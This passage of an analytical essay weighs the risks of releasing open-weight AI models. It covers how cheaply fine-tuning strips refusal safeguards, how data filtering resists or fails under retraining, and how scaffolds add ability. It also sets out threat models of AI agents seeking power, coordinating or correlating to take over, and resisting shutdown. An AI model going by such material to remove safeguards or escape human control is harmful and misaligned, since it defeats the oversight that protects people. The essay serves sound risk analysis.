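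Comparing two models' weights won't reveal that one was trained on the other's answers, a practice called distillation. People can also alter weights to defeat a comparison. Even strong evidence may not settle a dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in a model from the Chinese company Huawei and one of the Qwen models, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen, and Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

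### What public counts miss

None of these counts would include the fine-tuned model if the clinic's technician had kept it on the clinic's own computer. They would leave out the booking agent whether or not the technician published the model. Lambert and Brand point out that a large private deployment can register as a single download, because a company that has saved the weights can run them on as many machines as it likes. Download counts can also be too high, because automated tests and other software repeatedly fetch the same small models without anyone using them.

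Usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies that run models, suggest that many people who want a powerful open model use it as released and build their own software around it. In June 2025, DeepSeek's models produced up to 75.6 per cent of the text from the leading open models on OpenRouter, which Lambert and Brand attribute to heavy use of a few flagship models instead of a wide range of derivatives. MiMo-V2-Flash, which the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi released in December 2025, was producing 27.2 per cent by January. Lambert and Brand note that it had no comparable presence in Hugging Face downloads. Longpre and colleagues caution that OpenRouter has a limited selection of models and users.

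Public records show that many people modify released models, including more than a thousand who have published versions without safeguards. These records are much less useful for counting the modifications that could matter most. A hobbyist might publish a derivative for recognition or to help others, but a group planning an attack with one would have strong reasons to keep it private.

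## Whether built-in safeguards survive modification

Premise 3 is that a model's safeguards do not survive modification. The producers who publish models without safeguards show that removal is possible, but not how much effort it takes or whether a better safeguard would have survived. Both depend on where the safeguard is and how it changes the model.

### Safeguards that stay behind

The filters, monitoring and account bans that protect a closed service are not part of the model, so they don't apply when someone runs the weights elsewhere. Casper and colleagues note that even a filter published with the weights is trivial to disable.

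Such filters can still prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated misuse, and downstream developers can build them into products, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. The clinic would probably keep a filter that stopped its letters from giving dangerous advice, but somebody planning an attack would remove such filters.

Premise 3 is therefore safe to assume for safeguards outside the weights. It is harder to judge for safeguards trained into the weights, because every copy includes them and removing them takes some work.

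### Refusing and not knowing

After a model has learned from an enormous amount of text, most developers train it further on examples of refusing harmful requests. This changes what the model does with its knowledge but leaves most of the knowledge in place. A pharmacist who has promised not to discuss poisons still knows the doses and might break the promise, whereas someone who never studied pharmacy would have to study it before he could help a poisoner, however willing he was. Developers can try to create this kind of ignorance in a model by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

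Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured compliance with dangerous requests separately from related knowledge in two model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests with their safeguards in place, and with up to 95 per cent once the safeguards were removed. Their scores on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge hardly changed. Meta's safety training had evidently made the models refuse dangerous requests without removing the underlying knowledge.

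Researchers have also tried to remove knowledge from finished models, which they call unlearning. So far, a little further training has usually restored the knowledge, much as it undoes refusal training.

### What a few hundred steps cost

Each step of fine-tuning processes a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. Casper and colleagues write that researchers who propose new defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers test such defences, the best withstand several hundred steps.

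Three hundred steps is very little training. In an experiment in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), 10,000 steps covered 305 million tokens (words or parts of words), or about 30,000 tokens a step. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing for a model with 6.9 billion weights. At that rate, 300 steps cost $1.50. The cost is roughly proportional to model size, so 300 steps on a model 50 times as large might cost around $75.

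Going from a few hundred steps to a few thousand doesn't take much more skill. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment, code and expertise to run more. Only one person has to do it, since others can download the result. Tamper resistance therefore mainly measures the resources the first person needs.

### Tests on 21 models

Researchers have tested their defences in such different ways that the results are hard to compare. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering. The models had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, and five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened. Hossain and colleagues tried many settings for each kind of tampering and recorded the most harmful result. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1,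 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They discarded any result in which the model lost more than 10 per cent of its score on a general test, because a model that complies with harmful requests but can no longer answer ordinary questions poses little threat.

After the worst tampering, every model scored above 0.74. The unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. One of the hardened versions lowered the worst score by 0.12, but hardening also cut its score on the general test, before any tampering, from about 0.45 to about 0.18.

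Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models. None withstood the full range of tampering while preserving the model's abilities. Some of the defences were designed to resist weaker attackers. One of them, with carefully tuned settings, cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attempt. Against a full-strength attempt, no configuration of the two defences they tuned kept the score below 0.82.

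These scores measure how willing a model is and how convincing it sounds. A convincing answer can be wrong, so a model that scores 0.9 may not be much help to someone making a weapon. Most of the models were small, but in preliminary tests, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights scored 0.86 or more. There is therefore no sign yet that refusals are harder to remove from larger models.

### Losing safeguards by accident

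Fine-tuning on harmless material also made the models in these tests more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. The clinic's technician, who fine-tunes a model on two thousand letters, could therefore weaken its safeguards without meaning to. For the original Llama model with 8 billion weights, the average score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. Both averages use the worst result from many settings, so fine-tuning at an ordinary clinic may well weaken the safeguards less.

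The technician would probably never find out that the model's refusals had weakened. He would check whether the letters sounded right, and they would. If he then put the model online, he wouldn't mention this weakening in its description. Searches for models labelled as free of safeguards therefore miss derivatives like his.

A model with weakened safeguards does little harm if its users never ask it for anything dangerous, but the risk grows when other people can use it. Dombrowski and colleagues consider a case in which a well-meaning developer fine-tunes a model and publishes it or offers it as a service, and a malicious person then uses it. That person needs neither the skill nor the $1.50 to remove the safeguards.

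### Why the gap widens with scale

Dombrowski and colleagues estimate how dangerous a model is by multiplying the share of dangerous requests it complies with by its accuracy on the knowledge test. They do this with and without safeguards and call the difference the safety gap, an estimate of how much danger the safeguards prevent. In both model families, the gap was wider for larger models.

Suppose two models each comply with 4 per cent of dangerous requests with safeguards and 90 per cent without, a difference of 86 percentage points. The smaller model answers 55 per cent of the test questions correctly and the larger 85 per cent, roughly the biology scores of the smallest and largest Llama models. The safety gap is then 0.55 × 0.86, or about 0.47, for the smaller model and 0.85 × 0.86, or about 0.73, for the larger. The safeguards are equally fragile in both, but removing them exposes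 more knowledge in the larger model.

The measure is rough because the knowledge test uses harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones, and a model may do worse on the dangerous ones. Guessing alone would score 25 per cent, so the figures overstate the smaller models' knowledge most. The results also cover only two model families. But the reasoning doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If refusals can be removed at every size and larger models know more, removing them from each more capable release exposes more dangerous knowledge. A developer that tests only the version it is about to publish won't see this increase, because most of the models scored below 0.05 with safeguards in place, whatever their size.

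### Leaving dangerous material out of training

The most durable safeguard researchers have found is to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens each. They used ordinary data for one model and removed text related to biological threats from the data for the others.

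The filter was crude and erred on the side of removing too much. It flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list, which came to 8.42 per cent of the documents for the main phase of training. The strictest version discarded everything it flagged, including a good deal of harmless biology. Another version used a small classifier to recheck flagged documents from the final phase and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

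The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Multiple-choice tests of this kind are easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original test, for example. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model couldn't compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects held up.

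The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of text the filter had removed. They were more than ten times as resistant as models with the best defences that O'Brien and colleagues added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles quickly undid those added defences, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. If the clinic's base model had been filtered, the technician could hardly have taught it about pathogens by accident.

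### How much the ignorance is worth

A downstream user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned, as Tse and colleagues write, but can still teach it to the model. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that reversing the safeguard in O'Brien's experiment would cost less than $100 in computing if the user already has suitable data.

The main obstacle to retraining a filtered model could be the data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless test they used and its datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect truly hazardous material to be harder to assemble. It is unknown how good the data would have to be. The people best able to collect it are probably experts, who need the model's help least. Filtering may therefore hinder amateurs most, at least until someone else retrains the model and publishes it.

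Filtering a model's training data gives little protection where the missing data is available. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which are much smaller than leading language models and help biologists predict, for example, the effects of mutations. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and barely affected other tasks. The effect was greater in larger models. But further training on the missing proteins restored the performance, and for the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this cost between $47 and $79. They conclude that filtering works moderately well but that its effect does not last.

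In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering by pushing the model away from the unwanted subject at regular intervals during training. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. At about 1 billion weights, a model trained only with filtering needed 0.10 million tokens of further training to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. With the extra method, it needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. At 113 million weights, it needed only three times as many, so the method may work even better on larger models. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 70 training steps of the size that O'Brien and colleagues used.

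Filtering held out for 10,000 steps in one experiment and for the equivalent of about three in another, but neither figure is a general measure of how long filtering lasts. The experiments differ in subject, model size and, above all, what counts as recovery. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted the next word of a medical text. A model might improve at predicting words partly by picking up how such texts are written.

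### Knowledge supplied later, and skills that don't separate

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues showed their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions they couldn't otherwise answer. A scaffold that searches the web or a folder of papers could supply such passages automatically. One of the defences added after training prevented the models from using the passages, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the text.

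It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. If a search program can find the material, so can the person using the model. The model may then add little, though it could save that person a great deal of reading. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search their own fields better than outsiders do, and that the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test on large models. If so, a model that lacks knowledge of a field would be less useful even when it can search for the material.

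Filtering also depends on being able to remove dangerous knowledge without removing useful knowledge. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is specialised enough to remove without ruining a model for other work. Hacking is different, because finding software weaknesses to repair them takes most of the same skills as finding them to break in. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit skills so closely tied to useful ones. They also report that filtering failed in one test on gpt-oss, and that it has not produced durable safeguards for some narrow scientific topics. A capable model might also work out dangerous facts from harmless text that no filter would flag.

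### Whether filtering causes the resistance

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues raised a more basic challenge in October 2026. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they argue that a model that knows nothing about a subject may still learn it quickly. Their example is a tiny model with a single weight, *a*, that answers *aX* when given *X*. If *a* is 0, the answer is always 0 and reveals nothing about the task. But if the right answer is *X*, one training step can change *a* from 0 to 1 and make every answer correct.

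The same network can have different weights that give exactly the same answers but respond differently to further training. Rosati and colleagues then trained the filtered and unfiltered models released by O'Brien and colleagues on test questions for 293 steps, both in their released form and in an equivalent form with different weights. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in the training | Other questions |
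|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, equivalent form | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, equivalent form | 61.5% | 42.7% |

With its weights written in an equivalent form, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one did. The unfiltered model could also be made to look resistant, although nothing had been removed from its training data. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured was an artefact of how the weights were written.

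That goes further than the experiment allows. It lasted 293 steps and used test questions, while the original experiment ran for 10,000 steps on a large body of text. On questions outside the training, the equivalent form of the filtered model still trailed by six points, though three runs are too few to tell whether that gap is real. Rosati and colleagues are more careful in their discussion, saying that their result limits what filtering can guarantee, not whether it is useful. The result is still a problem for anyone who wants to rely on the original 10,000-step experiment. An attacker can choose whichever form learns fastest, so a developer would have to test many forms before claiming that a model resists retraining.

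Filtering has one benefit that the dispute doesn't affect. The model lacks knowledge of the filtered material until someone retrains it, and most people who download it will never do that.

### What premise 3 can claim

The premise is close to true for refusals. Anyone with moderate skill can remove them for a few dollars, people with no skill can download the result, and some refusals disappear by accident. A developer deciding whether to release a model should assume that some users will have a version that refuses nothing.

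The premise has to be weaker when the safeguard is that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't add that knowledge, and someone who wants to add it needs the right data as well as a little computing power. This safeguard could stop many amateurs from making a critical attempt with a biological weapon, but it probably wouldn't stop a well-funded group. It offers much less protection against an attempt that relies on hacking or on material the attacker already has.

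There is least evidence about whether a model's goals survive modification, although goals matter most for loss of control. Suppose a developer has trained a model to be honest with its overseers and to accept being switched off. Much of this training resembles the training for refusals, so it may be just as fragile. But most people who remove refusals want a more obedient model, and have no reason to want one that deceives them or resists being switched off. Hossain and colleagues tested only refusals, so their results don't show whether honesty and acceptance of shutdown survive. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also create bad dispositions that the base model didn't have.

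Filtering looks less promising here than it does for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but fails for general tendencies, which a model can pick up from almost anything. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests removing stories about misaligned AI, or information about how people test and monitor AI systems, but leaves this to future research. Premise 3 is an assumption for loss of control until someone tests whether good goals survive common kinds of modification.

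## More attempts, or more actors able to make one

Removing a model's safeguards can lead to an irrecoverable catastrophe only if the resulting system is able to cause one. Premise 4 claims that some of the systems people build from a released model have that ability. The expected number of critical attempts can be written as

*K* = *A* × *a* × *c*

*A* is the number of actors who hold the model, *a* is the average number of attempts per actor, and *c* is the share of attempts that are critical. An attempt means building a system with the model and operating it. Open release certainly raises *A*, but it raises *K* only if *c* is above zero. The numbers in the table are invented.

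| Situation | *A* | *a* | *c* | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many derivatives, none capable enough | 100,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewer actors, a few capable systems | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| The same actors try ten times each | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 10 |
| The many derivatives, after *c* has risen | 100,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 100 |

If *c* is zero, even 100,000 derivatives add no critical attempts. A thousand actors who make one attempt each add one critical attempt on average if *c* is 0.1 per cent. But if something later makes one in a thousand of the harmless derivatives dangerous, everyone who already holds the model will add to the expected number of critical attempts.

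Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply a similar formula to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They multiply the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. For seven of the nine kinds of attack they modelled, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of the time than with little or no AI. No single factor explained the increase across all seven, so counting attackers alone would miss much of it. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The experts they consulted disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

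*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adds a multiplier for how a developer releases a model. The multiplier is 1 for a service open to the public and lower for restricted access. It can exceed 1 for open weights, because people can copy the model, strip its safeguards and build it into autonomous tools. The paper's values are illustrative. If a model adds no harm, the result is zero however large the multiplier is.

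Neither formula measures *K*, the number of occasions on which a catastrophe could happen. Calculating the risk from *K* also requires knowing the chance that each attempt goes wrong and whether the failures are independent of one another.

### Why nobody can show that *c* is zero

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) quotes him to argue that developers should also specify whom they are worried about, and describes actors by their technical skill, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Weights that are useless to a lone amateur might be dangerous in a well-equipped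 laboratory, so *c* depends on who holds the model as well as on the model.

This makes the average misleading. Suppose 999 actors each build ten harmless agents, while one well-funded group builds ten systems, five of them critical. Then *c* is only 0.05 per cent, but *K* is 5. An investigator who picked 100 of the 1,000 actors at random and examined everything they had built would miss the group nine times out of ten.

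Ruling out very small values of *c* also takes a great deal of evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one attempt in a thousand is critical, an investigator would have to examine about 3,000 randomly chosen attempts and find no critical ones. Nobody can draw such a sample, because many attempts take place in private.

A slow improvement in ability can also raise *c* quite suddenly from zero to a substantial share. Anterola and colleagues report results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged 11 steps and never finished in 15 tries. Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, averaged 16 steps and never finished in ten tries. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 finished twice in ten tries and Mythos Preview six times.

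These are closed models, and taking over a simulated network is far less serious than an irrecoverable catastrophe. But someone who looked only at completed attacks would have seen no change until the spring of 2026. Ten tries is also a small number, and by the statistical method Anterola and colleagues use, zero successes in ten is compatible with a true success rate of up to 31 per cent.

### When many systems make one attempt

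Counting critical attempts also requires deciding where one ends and the next begins. For misuse, it makes sense to count each plan as one attempt. If three groups each use a model to prepare an attack, there are three attempts, however many copies of the model each group runs.

For loss of control, the count depends on how AI could come to disempower humanity, and it differs across Carlsmith's four forms of decisive strategic advantage. The last column of the table applies these categories to agents built from a released model.

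| Form of advantage | What it means | How released agents count |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Each capable agent is its own attempt |
| Coordination | A set of AIs could take over together and is able to coordinate | The whole set is one attempt |
| Short-term correlation | Humanity would lose control if a set of AIs all sought power within a short time, even without coordinating | All the agents running at that time may form one attempt |
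| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long time | Agents running years apart may form one attempt |

The formula suits unilateral advantage best. If a thousand agents could each take over alone, humanity's safety would depend on every one of them choosing not to. For the other three forms, an agent may be harmless alone but still belong to a dangerous set. Testing agents one at a time would then give a *c* of zero even though the set is a critical attempt.

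Carlsmith thinks people could prevent coordination by keeping AIs from communicating unobserved. That would not prevent a correlated failure, which doesn't require communication. A war might give many agents the same opportunity at once, or one agent's visible bid for power might prompt others to make their own.

Suppose 1,000 agents are running, each has a 1 per cent chance per month of starting to seek power, and people lose control if 50 are doing so at once. About ten start each month, so the number will reach about 50 after five months if nobody stops them, but almost never if people stop each one within a month. A long-term failure is therefore easier to prevent than a sudden one, if somebody notices the early cases. If a war sets off 100 agents in the same week, people have no time to react.

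Open release could affect these forms in opposite directions. Carlsmith wants to prevent unilateral advantage by keeping the rest of the world powerful enough to resist any single AI, which he expects may require other powerful AIs. Making capable models widely available might help with that, but those models could also form or join a set of AIs able to take over together.

### A thousand identical copies

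Suppose a thousand people download the same model and run it unchanged. If the model is well below the critical level, they add nothing to *K*. If it is capable enough for misuse and each person uses it to plan a separate attack, they make a thousand attempts. If one person runs all thousand copies on a single plan, that is one attempt with a thousand copies working on it.

Now suppose the model could take over if it tried. Carlsmith roughly counts running copies of an AI as a single agent if they share an origin and work towards the same outcome in the world. A thousand copies that all want the same future would then be one agent and, for the purposes of unilateral advantage, one attempt. If each copy cares only about its own survival or power, they are a thousand agents with conflicting aims. He compares them to clones of a selfish person, who would not regard a clone's success as his own.

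The number of copies can therefore matter even if it doesn't change the number of attempts. A thousand copies working together can do far more than one, and making copies is one way an AI could gain a decisive advantage.

### A thousand harmless fine-tunes

If a thousand clinics each fine-tune a model on their own letters, and the base model is below the critical level, the derivatives almost certainly are too, since learning how a clinic writes adds no dangerous ability. Most public derivatives are probably of this kind, so their number is little evidence about premise 4.

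If the base model is already capable enough, the clinics' harmless purpose no longer determines how to count their fine-tunes. Each fine-tune inherits the base model's abilities, and its goals may have changed along with its style. Carlsmith treats an updated AI as the same agent only if the update preserves its goals. A thousand fine-tunes could therefore count as one agent or as many, depending on whether they kept the base model's goals, which the clinics would have no reason to check.

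### One fine-tune that adds a dangerous skill

Suppose a professional team trains a model to design pathogens and publishes it. This adds only one derivative, but if three of the 2,000 people who download it use it to attempt an attack that could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe, *K* rises by three. One derivative can therefore add more to *K* than all the clinics' models combined.

Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the most capable version a well-resourced actor could produce by fine-tuning it. A closed model can be judged as its developer intends to run it, with monitoring and other safeguards. They conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured ability than a closed one.

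With this approach, a developer looks for the highest ability any derivative might reach, so the developer doesn't need to estimate how many derivatives there will be. The drawback is that the developer has to guess what somebody with better data or ideas could achieve.

### An old model with a better scaffold

In the last case, somebody publishes a much better scaffold for a model that people downloaded a year ago, without changing the weights. The scaffold is an ordinary program, so no new derivative appears on Hugging Face, but everyone who kept the model can now do more with it. If that takes the model past the critical level, *c* rises for all of them at once, and a release that was not critical at first becomes critical.

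This could happen only if scaffolds add a lot of ability. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways to improve finished models, including scaffolds, tools, better prompts and further training on generated data. It compares them by estimating how much more computing power the original training would have needed to achieve the same gain. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. When an improvement involved fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training, so many actors could afford it.

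That review included no new experiments and covered much weaker models than today's, but recent tests of scaffolds also find large gains. *AutoSaddler* (2026) describes a program that rewrites an agent's scaffold based on records of the agent's work. The program raised the success rate from 53 to 62 per cent on GAIA2, a benchmark for AI agents, and from 40 to 50 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at a computer's command line. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison by Starace in which changing the scaffold changed the same model's score by up to 28 points. *CoTrace* (2026) cites a finding by Yang and colleagues that small models with better scaffolds achieve much of the performance of leading models.

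### More reliable or more able

A model's score can improve because the model succeeds more reliably at what it could already do sometimes, or because it can do something new. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tried to distinguish the two by giving models many tries at each task. If only reliability has improved, the gain should shrink as the number of tries grows, because the model with the poorer scaffold eventually succeeds too.

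In one of their tests, LawBench, a model has to name the criminal charges that fit a case. On a single try, gpt-oss-20b with an optimised scaffold beat the much larger gpt-oss-120b with a basic one by 16 percentage points. By the eleventh try, the larger model had caught up. After 64 tries, it had solved 60 per cent of the cases and the smaller model 56 per cent.

Replacing the basic scaffold with the better one raised the smaller model's score by 25 points on a single try, but by only 3 points after 64 tries. Most of the single-try gain was in reliability, since about 21 of the 25 points came from cases the model could already solve at least once in 64 tries.

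Scaffolds added more new ability when the model had to look things up or use other software. For example, a small Qwen model had to find out who produced the film *Blow Out*. With the basic scaffold, it repeated the original question in its second search and failed in all 128 tries. With a better scaffold, it searched instead for what its first search had turned up and answered correctly 122 times.

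Gains on hard tasks were smaller. On the hard questions in the same test, the best scaffold raised the share the small model solved within 128 tries from 70.7 to 73.2 per cent, while a Qwen model four times its size solved 78 per cent with the basic scaffold. On hard tasks in a set of simulated applications, gpt-oss-120b improved from 82.5 to as much as 92.1 per cent with a different scaffold, but it could also reach 92.1 per cent with the basic scaffold by reasoning for longer. None of the selected scaffolds beat the stronger comparison on the hard tasks.

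Causing a catastrophe would probably be harder than anything in these tests, so the results suggest that a better scaffold won't turn a weak model into a critical one. But greater reliability can matter a lot in a long task. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting each of 32 steps right, it completes the whole task about 3 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent per step, that rises to about 38 per cent. An attacker who can try only once before the police arrive would care more about reliability than about what the agent might achieve in 64 tries.

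The same weights can also do more if their holder pays for more computing. In the simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues describe, letting models process 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved their performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. As computing gets cheaper, people can run an old model for longer at the same cost.

A model released far below the critical level will probably stay there, but one released just below it could cross it later, and the developer may not know how large the margin is. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model whenever its tools or its abilities as an agent change materially. If the weights are already public, though, a bad result comes too late for the developer to restrict the model.

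### Whether ever weaker actors will have the ability

Yudkowsky expects ever weaker actors to become able to destroy the world, even if no one releases a model. He argues that the necessary chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing their methods, so building a lethal system takes a shrinking share of the world's computing power. If all the powerful actors refrained from building one, they would only delay this, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. Open release would speed it up, because actors who download a model don't have to train it.

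The best reply is that using a model is much easier than building a better one. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander says he objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open, when people expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak. Anyone with the algorithm might then have been able to compete with the leading companies. He thinks people with an open-weight model can use it but can't improve on it, now that progress takes enormous amounts of computing.

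That claim is too strong if it means that weak actors can't improve the model at all, since fine-tuning and scaffolds can do that. It is more convincing if it means that few of them could train a successor. In that case, a release gives weak actors roughly the abilities of one model, while Yudkowsky is worried about actors who can go on to build more capable ones.

How much extra attempts matter also depends on how dangerous each one is. If an attempt has a 95 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, going from one attempt to a hundred raises the total risk by at most 5 percentage points. In the earlier example of a hundred independent attempts at 1 per cent each, the risk rose from 1 to 63 per cent. Extra attempts should therefore worry someone who considers each attempt fairly safe more than they worry Yudkowsky, who expects the first failure to kill everyone. He would have more reason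 to object to a release that made the first attempt happen sooner.

### Whether the leading models would protect everyone else

Alexander thinks open weights add little to the danger of an AI takeover, whether or not the leading companies can align their own models. If they can't, the world is already in danger, and hobbyists with older models won't be what ruins it. If they can, their models can use a six-month lead to warn people and prepare, and he expects defence to keep the advantage after that.

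One weakness is that there are cases between the two possibilities. Some companies might succeed while others fail, or a model might be aligned well enough for office work but not for defending the world. Another is that Alexander writes in the same essay that governments hate preparing for approaching disasters and act only once something has gone wrong. If so, they might well ignore six months of warnings. His best answer would be that aligned AIs could do much of the preparation, but their owners and governments would still have to let them.

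Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, defends a similar position in an exchange quoted in the February 2026 essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*. He guesses that a minor laboratory might publish a dangerous model in 2028, about a year after closed models reach the same level. He expects that by then vast numbers of superintelligent AIs would be working for governments and companies. If a terrorist group used the open model to make a biological weapon, these AIs would probably discover the group, and would know how to limit the damage if they didn't. He says he is not confident of this.

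The essay replies that such protection would require worldwide surveillance of AI users, which no country could set up alone and which could itself become a tool of oppression. It adds that early signs that AI could help people make biological weapons have appeared before the superintelligent defenders exist. On loss of control, it argues that a careful company can keep control of its own models but can do nothing about the many other people who will deploy powerful open-weight models with few or no precautions.

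These are good reasons not to rely on defenders who don't exist yet. But the essay doesn't show that open-weight models will reach the critical level before adequate defences are in place, and surveillance isn't the only defence. Tse and colleagues mention requiring companies that sell DNA to check what customers order, and using AI to detect cyberattacks. Such measures make an attack harder whichever model the attacker has, so they can reduce *c* without anyone finding the copies. They help much less against an AI that could find another way to take over.

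### What the lack of evidence on loss of control means

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks for lack of evidence that publishing a model's weights adds to the danger. Their framework would still suspend the release of any model that crosses certain red lines, some of which concern loss of control.

One of the two organisations behind this judgement, Z.AI, publishes open-weight models and benefits if people consider them safe, which is a reason to check the claim but doesn't make it wrong. People who believe that open release makes loss of control more likely should be able to say what they have observed, but so far they mostly offer reasons to expect it. They argue that more people will deploy agents carelessly, nobody can monitor all of them, and nobody can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

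The best reply is that if no open-weight model has yet been able to escape human control, the evidence would look the same whether or not open release increases the number of critical attempts. A town that has never flooded can't learn from its records whether its new houses are on safer ground than its old ones. We could learn more from the lack of evidence if capable systems had been running for years under both open and closed release, with similar results.

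### How premise 4 applies to misuse

For misuse, only people who would try to cause a catastrophe add to *K*. Suppose a million people hold a model and ten of them want to kill as many people as possible. If each of the ten makes one attempt and one in ten of those attempts is critical, *K* is 1. It stays at 1 if the number of harmless users doubles.

The model's effect on those ten people depends on whether it gives them something they lack. Of Zhang's six attributes, today's models mainly supply knowledge and technical skill. They don't supply a laboratory, money or loyal accomplices. A group that has these and lacks only expertise therefore gains the most, while an isolated amateur may still be unable to use the advice. This could change if AI agents become able to earn money, order materials and hire people.

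No test has established that an open-weight model has reached the critical level for misuse, but developers are finding it harder to rule out that their models could give serious help with weapons. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. That statement does not establish that the model can give such help, and not every weapon of mass destruction could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe.

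Alexander expects small attacks to give warning before large ones, partly because he thinks AI will make attacks more frequent and deadlier at the same time. In the formula, *a* or the number of willing attackers would rise while *c* was still close to zero, producing the warning. That seems plausible for hacking, which many people already attempt for money. It is much less certain for biological attacks, because so few people want to carry them out.

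Premise 4 is therefore likely to become true for misuse once open-weight models can supply what a few determined groups are missing. The number of derivatives hardly affects when that will happen.

### How premise 4 applies to loss of control

Loss of control can lead to a catastrophe that nobody wanted. If a million people each run one agent to help with their appointments, and one agent in a thousand could take over alone, there are a thousand critical attempts. The number of downstream actors therefore matters much more for loss of control than for misuse, as soon as *c* is above zero.

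But whether an agent has a decisive strategic advantage depends on the opposition it faces. A model that could take over today's world might fail in a world defended by more capable, aligned AIs. Defences can lower *c* for a model that people have already downloaded, just as better scaffolds can raise it. Alexander in effect argues that closed models will keep *c* at or near zero for the open-weight models that lag behind them. That is reasonable for unilateral advantage, as long as the closed models are aligned and people let them prepare.

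It is less reassuring about correlated failures, in which no single agent needs to be stronger than the defenders. Open release would add agents that nobody monitors centrally, so people might notice the early cases too late. In the example of 1,000 agents, the outcome depended on whether somebody stopped the ten that went wrong each month. Closed models could be part of the same failure, and might outnumber the open ones, but their developers can at least switch them off if they notice in time.

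The protection against unilateral advantage also depends on the best closed models staying ahead of open-weight ones. If a developer publishes a model as capable as the best closed ones, no stronger system exists to contain it, and every agent people build from it could be a critical attempt.

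## Whether derivatives of one model fail together or separately

According to premise 5, systems built from the same base model can fail separately, so each one adds to the risk. But they share most of their weights, and a flaw in those weights could make them all fail together.

### Common-cause failure

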